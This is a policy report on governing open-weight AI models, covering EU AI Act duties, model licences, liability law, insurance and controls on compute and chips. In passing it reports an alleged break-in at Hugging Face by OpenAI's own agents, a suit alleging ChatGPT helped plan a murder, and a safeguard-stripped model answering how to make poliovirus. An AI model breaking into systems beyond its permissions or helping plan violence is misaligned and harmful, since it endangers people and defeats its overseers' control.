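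The tool is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes emergency patient triage. It may also qualify as a medical device. The Commission's draft guidance, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), exempts some tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision, such as pointing staff to relevant data. It does not exempt a tool that makes a specific recommendation, and a ranking of patients is surely one. The guidance also treats high-risk uses as part of a product's purpose if the supplier presents the product as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses.

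| Who | Main duties under the AI Act | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open model | Copyright policy and training summary, plus risk testing and incident reports if the model has systemic risk | Already in force, but August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
| Supplier, as provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, technical documentation, a formal assessment that the system meets the rules, and a design that allows logging and human oversight | 2 December 2027 for a use listed in Annex III, 2 August 2028 for a medical device |
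| Clinic, as deployer | Follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, suspend it and report if it seems dangerous, keep logs for at least six months, tell patients about it | The same dates |
| Individual using the model privately | None | |

The supplier has the most to do, although it did not train the model and may know little about it. Article 25 therefore requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. However, a company that downloads a model from a repository may never have had any contact with the developer. A separate exemption also frees many open-source developers from giving documentation to businesses that build on their models. The supplier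 would then have to find the model's weaknesses itself, though it can do this thoroughly because it has the weights.

Stating the clinic's duties is easier than checking that it meets them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that mid-sized companies usually have record-keeping policies but often can't show that those policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Some offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. An inspector can find the clinic but still has to visit and ask who has the authority to overrule the tool.

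Inspectors cannot yet enforce the high-risk duties because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The duties for listed uses had been due on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in service when the new dates arrive will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that sells the tool in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid the duties indefinitely, though most software companies would find that hard. In the meantime, patients depend mainly on medical and data protection law and on claims for compensation.

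The clinic could not avoid the duties by fine-tuning the model itself, because it would then be both provider and deployer. Andrš (2026) similarly argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that general-purpose models may fall under the Act even if a company never releases them.

Suppose an anonymous person runs the same fine-tuned model at home to decide whether a chest pain is serious. The Act's definition of a deployer, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, excludes "personal non-professional activity", so this person doesn't have to assign an overseer, keep logs or register anything. The model may give the same wrong answer it would have given in the clinic, but no nurse would be there to notice.

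The exclusion is sensible because inspecting people's private health questions would be intrusive. But it also means that the Act creates no record when someone at home uses a model for fraud. The fraud is still a crime, but the police have to find the culprit by other means. If the person instead starts selling triage advice online, the professional duties apply again, and there will probably be a web host and a payment firm that the authorities can approach.

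### Model cards, use policies and licences

Developers of open models also try to influence later users through the documents they publish with the weights. A model card describes what the model can do and how it performed in tests. An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses, and a licence gives legal permission to use and share the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. All but two had a card and 425 stated a licence, but only 106 had a use policy.

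A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance. Coverage varied mainly by developer, with cards from Meta and Google using many more safety-related words than Qwen's. Chae and colleagues measured coverage by counting keywords, which probably makes the cards look better than they are. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a reference to a model's coding capabilities would count as coverage of those dangers.

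A good card would help the clinic's supplier a great deal, but it goes out of date as soon as someone retrains the model, and it can't restrain anybody. Use policies are meant to restrain people, but Chae and colleagues doubt that courts would enforce most of them. American judges have generally been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, if users had no real notice of them.

Many usage policies also conflict with the model's licence. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers 223 of the 500 models, gives broad permission to use and redistribute the work. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under it but separately publishes a policy restricting their use, which the model cards don't mention. A user who broke the policy could argue that the licence allowed it. Copyright also may not protect model weights at all, since it requires a human author. If it doesn't, a copyright licence gives the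 developer little to enforce.

Traditional open-source licences can't restrict what a model is used for, so some developers have written their own, as Meta did for its Llama models. Custom licences with use restrictions cover 89 of the 500 models. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in a licence without withdrawing the open-source exemption, so a European developer could forbid some dangerous uses and keep its lighter duties. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache licence so that it includes the use policy and rests on more than copyright. They also want model cards to list which other models shaped the model described, for example through distillation.

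The developer would still be unable to see who breaks the terms. Chae and colleagues concede this and hope that other pressures will help, such as making users acknowledge the rules before they download a model, or having repositories remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They list whether these measures reduce misuse as an open question.

However, a written restriction can protect the company that writes it. Under Article 25, if a business turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help by handing over documentation and explaining known failures. The provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should make that change. A sentence forbidding medical use may therefore do more to relieve the provider of this duty than to keep the system out of clinics.

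### Who will obey?

Critics object that all these rules bind only the law-abiding. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, compares this to the argument that gun bans leave guns only in the hands of outlaws. He replies that governments have banned guns anyway and improved public safety. He adds that everyday use of AI also carries significant and foreseeable risks, and that the law can reach ordinary companies, repositories and cloud providers. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, and most businesses would not want to use it there.

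MacCarthy argues for government review of models before release and a ban on those that fail, but his reply applies at least as well to rules on use. If a triage tool regularly underrates one group's symptoms, patients get hurt even if the developer, the supplier and the clinic all meant well. An employer using a biased model can likewise reject good applicants without intending to discriminate. Most such organisations will follow a clear rule, particularly if they might be inspected.

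He gives no figure for how much AI harm comes from ordinary organisations, but disobedience matters less in their case, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see 20,000 patients a year, and their triage tool dangerously misjudges one patient in 2,000. That makes 10,000 dangerous errors a year. If proper oversight catches half of them, a rule that every clinic follows prevents 5,000. If 100 clinics ignore the rule, it still prevents 4,500, only a tenth fewer.

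The same rule would achieve almost nothing against 20 people planning a catastrophe, because the only people who matter in that case are the ones who would ignore it. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer would have worked. Requiring clinics to keep logs for six months could not have prevented the exchange. If the answer would have worked, the next chance to stop a real attacker would come when they tried to buy materials.

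## The case for liability

If the clinic's triage tool ranks a patient too low and her appendix bursts while she waits, she can sue without waiting for an inspector. Supporters of liability expect the threat of such lawsuits to change how everyone from developer to user behaves. A developer would test more before publishing, and a supplier would check how its tool handles unusual symptoms. Lawmakers would not have to foresee every harm, because the companies that might have to pay would have a reason to look for harms themselves.

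Liability can also take effect sooner than inspection. The AI Act's duties for tools like this one begin in December 2027 at the earliest, but new European product liability rules cover tools that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

### What the victim has to prove

In a negligence case, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under a formula some American judges and scholars use, a defendant was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a $20,000 test would have revealed a flaw that had a 5% chance of causing a $2 million injury. The expected harm was $100,000, so skipping the test was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that the formula is contested, and that developers may claim AI agents are useful enough to justify even large risks.

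Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. *Unsettled Law* (2024) asks whether the law should treat generative AI this way, partly because a court would struggle to tell whether a developer had been negligent. Open weights make negligence a little easier to judge, since the victim's expert can examine the model. But the developer still holds the records of how it trained and tested the model, and the version that did the damage may be on a computer nobody has found.

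Under either standard, the victim has to prove causation. A developer could argue that its release made no difference because the attacker would have used another model. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it gets easier to make as the number of equivalent models grows.

The defendant must usually also have been able to foresee the kind of harm, though not its details. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) illustrates this with a 1949 Mississippi case in which a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in a room with an open gas flame. A rat caught fire, ran back into the machine and set off an explosion that killed him. His employer was liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though the way it started was not. Similarly, a company that knows its model sometimes behaves erratically can't escape liability just because one failure was bizarre.

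### When a criminal comes in between

In misuse cases, another person freely chooses to commit a crime. Courts sometimes treat that choice as breaking the chain of causation, which leaves only the criminal liable. But they may hold a defendant responsible if the crime was exactly what the defendant should have guarded against. For example, if an intruder attacks a guest at a hotel with broken locks, the hotel may have to compensate the guest.

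*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that developers should be able to blame a user who got around their safeguards only if the attack was sophisticated, not if the safeguards were weak. Open-weight developers would find it hard to meet this standard. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are available to download, so a developer publishing weights in 2026 can hardly claim that the removal of its own model's safeguards was unforeseeable.

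The victim still has to show what the developer should have done differently. A company hosting the model could have monitored the user's account or closed it, but for a developer that released the weights, the only effective precaution may have been not to publish them. A judge may hesitate to call publication careless when so many respectable companies do it. The victim has a much better case if the developer skipped a standard safety test or ignored an alarming result.

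People who modify a model have less excuse for the harm it causes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that the risks they introduce may be easier to foresee, and offers clearer tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) as an alternative to new regulation. Someone who trains a model specifically to write scam emails, for example, can foresee that it will be used for scams. But a victim has to find the modifier before suing them. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) considered a terrorist who starts a pandemic with the help of a model whose safeguards someone had removed. It concluded that, under the AI Act as then drafted, the unknown modifier would probably be liable and the original developer would not.

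### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. It covers products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May from 9 December. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

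The patient would have to prove that the triage tool was defective and that the defect harmed her. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, she need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the supplier proves otherwise. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The supplier cannot limit its liability by contract, and national law cannot cap it.

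The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover a hobbyist who posts a model on a repository. But a company can act commercially without charging, and the directive does not specify how the exclusion applies to a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks a free tool on a company's website probably would not qualify for the exclusion. The directive also mentions AI systems but not weights, and it does not count information as a product, so a developer could argue that weights are only a file of numbers and fall outside the rules.

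A company that builds free software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software as well as in its own. For example, if a company supplies a clinic with a product built on a hobbyist's free model, it can't avoid liability by telling an injured patient to sue the hobbyist. If the model's developer supplied it commercially, the patient may be able to sue both companies and recover the full amount from either.

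Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial under the directive if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way its maker had not foreseen, and creates or increases a danger. This test suits open weights better than the AI Act's computing threshold, because removing safeguards rarely takes enough computing to reach it. But if the developer's risk assessment anticipated that people would remove the safeguards, a modifier could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. A modifier can also avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect.

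Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, unless they use it only for work. They can also claim for the loss or corruption of data, but not data they use for work, even if they also use it privately. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. Victims of fraud or a biased hiring tool have to rely on other laws.

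A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. If hackers get into the triage tool through a security hole and a patient dies, the supplier can't reduce its liability by the hackers' share. But a model that gives a terrorist good advice is harder to call defective. The European Union says that foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and its examples include misuse by a distracted machine operator or a child. Building a weapon seems very different from these examples.

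Under the directive, a manufacturer that still controls its product also remains liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply necessary security updates. A developer that publishes weights can't update other people's copies, so it may be able to argue that its control ended with the release. In that respect, the directive is easier on companies that give up control of their products.

### Late laws and American lawsuits

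EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, while twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria had a ministry draft, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on 4 December. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

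The United States has no equivalent. Victims mostly rely on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed over alleged defects in its app, but not over the ideas its chatbot expressed. This resembles the EU's distinction between software and information, and it may matter a great deal when the harm comes from what a model writes.

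Since January 2026, a defendant in California who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers people who modify open models, but a developer can still argue that a human criminal caused the harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the legal nonprofit LASST is relying on the rule in a suit over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

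A lawsuit reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* is closer to the problem of misuse. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder. But OpenAI hosted that model and could have monitored the conversation. American courts do not seem to have decided yet whether a developer is liable for a crime committed with weights that someone else downloaded and altered.

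Congress may act first. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles outsiders face in suing AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators of AI agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Neither bill is law. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it could strengthen victims' rights in some states and weaken them in others. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing their own liability proposals (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

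### A company can lose only what it has

Suppose a developer is worth $1 billion, and a planned release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the developer can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is at most 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million.

Now suppose that filtering the training data would cost $50 million and eliminate the risk. The public would avoid $1 billion of expected harm, but the developer would spend $50 million to save itself $10 million. If it cared only about money, it would skip the filtering. Doubling the damages wouldn't change that decision, because damages of either size would bankrupt the developer.

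This calculation also assumes that the victims always win. If they had a one-in-five chance of tracing the attack to the model and proving their case, the expected payment would drop to $2 million. A company's limited assets matter much less for smaller harms, since a company worth $1 billion can pay for a $5 million injury in full. Alibaba and Meta could pay far more than $1 billion, although a large company may try to protect itself by releasing models through a subsidiary with few assets.

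A government could require developers to buy insurance before they publish a powerful model, much as drivers must. With $10 billion of cover, the developer and its insurer could pay $11 billion between them, and the expected payment would rise to $110 million. A fair premium would be at least $100 million. If the insurer waived the premium for a developer that filtered its data, spending $50 million on filtering would now make sense. A flat premium would not add to the incentive to filter, and could even make the developer less careful, because someone else would pay for most of the damage.

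Insurers would find that premium very hard to set, because they have no record of past AI catastrophes and can't monitor the copies after a release. A single attack could also produce claims on many policies at once. Insurers might decline to cover the largest risks at any affordable price, which would turn compulsory insurance into a ban on release for everyone except the richest companies.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then still have the money to pay for the risk it took. Weil would drop the usual requirement that the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly, and he also supports compulsory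 insurance.

Suppose the same release has a 20% chance of causing a near miss with $10 million of damage. A court would have to award nearly $5 billion for each near miss to make the developer bear the remaining $990 million of expected harm through near misses alone. The developer has only $1 billion, but a 20% chance of losing all of it is an expected payment of $200 million. That is twenty times as much as before, and enough to make the $50 million filtering worthwhile.

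American courts would probably not go that far under current law. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the ordinary damages, although judges have sometimes taken potential harm into account. At nine to one, the developer would pay $100 million for the near miss, and its expected payment would be only $20 million. The court would also need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. And the remedy works only if near misses happen first and someone connects them to the model, neither of which is certain with an engineered virus.

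### Missing defendants and old releases

The victim of a scam email or fake video may not know which model produced it. California's highest court dealt with a comparable problem in 1980, when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let them claim damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. This would work badly for open models. The pills were essentially identical, whereas models differ in their safeguards, and download counts are a poor measure of which models people use, so a careful developer might have to pay for harm done with a careless developer's model.

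If a model's modifier is anonymous, the victim may know exactly which file caused the damage but not who made it. Under the directive, if no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. This could apply to a shop selling AI software of unknown origin, but probably not to a repository that carries a hobbyist's free model, since legally the model was never on the market. Some American proposals would penalise hosts simply for carrying Chinese models, and copyright owners have long sued intermediaries over what their users share.

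If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in Europe. But when a German company downloads weights directly from a Chinese developer's page, there may be no importer, and most open-source developers don't have to appoint a representative under the AI Act. An American court can order a Chinese company to pay, but collecting the money is difficult if the company has no assets abroad, which may be true of a small laboratory in Hangzhou but isn't true of Alibaba.

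Once a model's weights are public, liability can no longer influence the decision to publish them, but it can still compensate people who are harmed and influence what businesses do with the weights. The new directive doesn't apply to products placed on the market before the cut-off, so a claim against Z.AI over its September release of GLM-5.3 would fall under older law. But a supplier that builds GLM-5.3 into a new medical product next year will be liable under the new rules, because the product is new.

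A legislature could go further and make developers pay for past releases. The American Superfund law of 1980 made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped before the law existed. It came too late to prevent the dumping, but it funded some of the cleanup. Victims might be compensated under a similar AI law, and developers might learn from it that today's releases could be costly later. Developers would object, with some justice, that they had followed the rules of the time.

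The directive allows countries to set up schemes to compensate victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue. A levy on AI companies could finance such a scheme. Someone injured by an anonymously modified model would then be compensated, but whoever modified it would have no more reason to stop than before. The levy would deter developers from riskier releases only if they had to pay more for them.

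### Would liability stop useful releases?

A developer that gives away a model receives little of its value. Suppose a release would be worth $500 million to the public but only $5 million to the developer, in publicity and new customers, and would cause $20 million of expected harm. The public would be much better off with the model. But if strict liability made the developer pay for all the harm, it would lose $15 million by publishing the weights, so it would keep them private. A company that hosts its model can pass such costs on to its customers, so strict liability would discourage open releases more than hosted ones.

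This is a good argument against making developers pay for every scam email. But it does not apply to the developer in the earlier example, whose release carries $1 billion of expected harm. If that release is worth $500 million to the public, liability should discourage it.

Developers can't realistically monitor or prevent misuse once the weights are out, as opponents of liability also point out. But this is mainly a reason not to blame them for what happens afterwards. Before release, they can still test the model, filter its training data and decide whether to publish.

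European politicians are having a similar argument. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and lawmakers are split over whether to bring the rules back. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Green lawmaker remarks that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

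One compromise is a safe harbour, which protects a company from certain claims if it meets set conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would offer this to developers who submit to oversight by government-authorised private bodies. They could not be sued in tort over users' misuse of their models, but would remain liable for harm from their own use and for breaches of statutes such as consumer protection law. A weaker version would only presume that the developer wasn't at fault, and the victim could try to prove otherwise. (The "safe harbor" in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* is different: it would protect companies from antitrust claims, in exchange for regular open-weight releases that had passed independent risk evaluations.)

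For open weights, the value of a safe harbour depends on what the developer has to do to earn it. If the oversight body tests only the model as released, the developer gets protection without showing that a version with its safeguards removed is safe. Requiring a test of that version would give developers a stronger reason to filter their training data. Under a full safe harbour, though, someone harmed by an anonymous user of a certified model would have no claim against the developer, who may be the only party they can find. A rebuttable presumption in the developer's favour would at least let them sue if the developer had hidden a bad test result.

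## The case for controlling the computers that run the models

An injured person can't sue a user nobody can identify, but that user still needs a computer. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, whereas the chips that run the largest models cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a handful of companies. A government that can't recall the weights may still be able to influence who runs them and how many copies run at once. Some researchers therefore want regulators to focus more on inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggested monitoring inference compute, among other inputs, because the size of a training run was becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

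### How much hardware a model needs

A model runs at normal speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's model card for one of the largest open-weight models, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and stores each in 4 bits, or half a byte, so the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Many data-centre chips have 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs 18 such chips for the weights alone, plus some more memory for the conversations it is working on.

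| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits each | Hardware for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 18 chips of 80 gigabytes |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 gigabytes | 2 chips of 80 gigabytes |
| A mid-sized open model | 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | One gaming card |

GLM-5.3 is an awkward case for supporters of hardware controls. Z.AI held it back for three weeks because it was so good at hacking, yet at 4 bits it would run comfortably on three data-centre chips or on some expensive desktop computers.

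A single user could afford to run even K3, because the 18 chips it needs would rent for $54 an hour, assuming $3 per chip. One set of chips can handle many requests at once, but if each set served 100 people, a million simultaneous users would still need 10,000 sets, or 180,000 chips. Nobody can assemble that many without the chipmaker and the power company knowing. A million copies of the 30-billion-weight model, however, could run on a million gaming computers that people already own.

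A patient user can also run K3 with far fewer chips. K3 consists largely of specialised blocks and uses only a few of them at each step, so it needs about 104 billion of its weights, or 52 gigabytes, to produce each token. Someone could keep the whole file on a fast drive and read in the parts as K3 needs them. At 10 gigabytes a second, each token would take about five seconds and a 1,000-token answer nearly an hour and a half. But K3 always reasons before it answers, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would add more than a day.

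### When each answer takes more computing

Developers used to improve their models mainly by training bigger ones on more data. They have since found that a model often does better if it reasons for longer, or attempts a problem many times, before it answers. This shifts some of the cost from the developer to whoever runs the model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the shift makes open weights somewhat less important, because people who download the weights for free must still pay for the computing to run them.

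If running a model well takes 100 times as much computing, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Suppose the cost of an answer rises from 10 cents to $10. A company that wants a million answers will pay $10 million instead of $100,000, and getting the weights for free saves it relatively little. But someone who wants a single answer pays only $10, which would hardly stop them.

Ord recognises this problem and warns that some kinds of misuse could become easier, such as finding out how to make a chemical or biological weapon, because more models could reach the required standard if someone spent enough on a few tasks. His earlier paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said, without the "somewhat", that open weights would pose less of a proliferation danger. The later wording is better because the kinds of misuse that could become easier include some of the worst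 harms.

The argument also depends on how developers use the extra computing. They can have a model reason at length during training and then teach a new model to reach the same answers directly. The improvement is then in the new model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it without having to repeat the long reasoning. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model partly on the output of the earlier o1. For the argument to hold, extra computing must also keep improving results, and Ord notes that the gains often level off.

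Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find the same trend less comforting, because open models can catch up with closed ones if a smaller model can make up for its size by reasoning for longer. They cite an experiment in which researchers had a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights combine and improve many attempts, and it matched OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini on some tasks. Stored at 4 bits each, those weights take up 2 gigabytes. Using more computing power therefore makes mass use more expensive, but it also lets a determined person do more with a file that is already public.

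### What a cloud company can see

Few people own 18 data-centre chips, so most people who want to run K3 have to use a commercial provider. Some cloud companies rent out machines and let customers install whatever they like. Others host open models themselves and charge customers to use them.

A company that rents out machines can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It can often tell whether the customer is training a model or answering users, because training keeps many chips busy for weeks, while users' requests arrive in small pieces and peak during the day. But it can't normally tell whether a model is translating manuals or writing scam letters. To find out, it would have to look inside the rented machine, and encryption may prevent that.

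Know-your-customer rules would at least let cloud providers know who their customers are. The US Commerce Department proposed such rules for American providers in 2024. The industry group i2Coalition told the department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses. Identity checks would cost them proportionately more than they would cost Amazon. A criminal who fails a check at one company can also try a smaller one or use a stolen identity.

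Even a large AI company may know little about its users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, which Moonshot could not have done with K3.

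A company that hosts an open model has much the same powers over its customers as OpenAI, so regulators could give it many of the same duties. The company could also refuse to host versions with their safeguards removed.

Most of the necessary tools already exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to govern AI while it is running and found that 15 rest on technology already in commercial use, including usage meters, account checks, output filters and the ability to suspend a customer. The ratings are based mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, so they describe large, professional hosts. They also assess whether the technology is available, not whether it would stop someone trying to evade it.

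Ansari combined three levels of skill with four roles, including user, deployer and modifier. Output filtering was adequate in only two of the 12 combinations, and no tool was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Retraining a model can defeat the controls inside it, but the host's own filters and account limits may still work, which is the best argument for putting duties on hosts.

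Records help investigators only if they still exist when investigators request them. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that some customers can arrange for it to keep none. If police take four months to trace a crime to a host, the relevant conversation may be gone.

### The American rule on rented chips

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could legally rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power wasn't an export. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the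 limits on shipping chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

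That is enough for 42 sets of 18 chips, with each set running K3 for many users. The rule therefore limits only large operations. To stop companies from splitting a large operation into small ones, it adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit. It also covers later changes of use, so an operator can't import chips for a permitted customer and then switch them to a Chinese one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

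For weights that are already public, the rule probably changes who profits from running them more than who can use them. Moonshot may have to serve fewer customers from rented chips, but an American cloud company can still host K3. The rule depends on where a customer's parent company is based, not on what the customer does, so it wouldn't affect a fraud gang with an American company and 50 rented chips. The rule could do more to slow the training of the next Chinese model.

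The same rule removed AI model weights from the American export control list. The government had added the weights of closed models in January 2025, as part of a wider package that it stopped enforcing a few months later. Officials have thus given up this control on weights but kept trying to control the chips.

Some chip sellers must also look beyond the first buyer. Since January 2026, the United States has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but only if the exporter meets conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

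### Checks built into the chip

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping documents to hide the chips' destination. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to run nearly 300 copies of K3.

A location check would make such smuggling easier to detect. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may just be busy. The check doesn't reveal what the chip is doing.

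Hardware attestation can also reveal what software a chip has loaded. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so an inspector could confirm that a data centre was running an approved version of a model. Ansari expects this to be feasible for hosted models within two or three years, because Nvidia and some cloud companies already sell the underlying technology. Certificates for individual answers would take perhaps five to ten years.

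Attestation works well for an operator that wants to prove it follows the rules. The chip would have to block unapproved software, or slow it down, to stop an operator that breaks the rules. Gomes discusses limits of this kind and thinks governing hardware is more promising than restricting open models. But a chip that runs only approved models would also obstruct a university that wants to retrain one, and somebody would have to run the approval system. Gomes suggests an international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

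### Cheaper models and ordinary computers

The amount of hardware needed for any given ability keeps falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Mozilla's figure for models about as good as GPT-4 was roughly threefold. The rate depends heavily on the task, and an earlier Epoch analysis that Gomes cites found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold.

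K3's weights take about 93 times as much memory as those of the 30-billion-weight model that fits on a gaming card. If the memory needed for K3's abilities fell threefold a year, that gap would close in about four years. If it fell 13-fold a year, the gap would close in 21 months. The slower rate is probably closer to the truth, because prices also fall for reasons that don't make models smaller, such as competition and better chips.

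Chip controls can't do much about this trend. Gomes cites Stanford University figures showing that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, while hardware costs fell by around 30% a year. Cheaper hardware alone would have roughly halved the price. Most of the remaining drop must have had other causes, including smaller models and more efficient software. Distillation contributes because a small model trained on a large one's answers can run on much cheaper hardware.

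Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on their own computers. Ansari concedes that the monitoring tools have nothing to monitor when a model runs on a private machine with no network supervisor, so any control would have to be in the hardware. Gaming cards are a poor place for such controls because millions of people own them and use them for other things.

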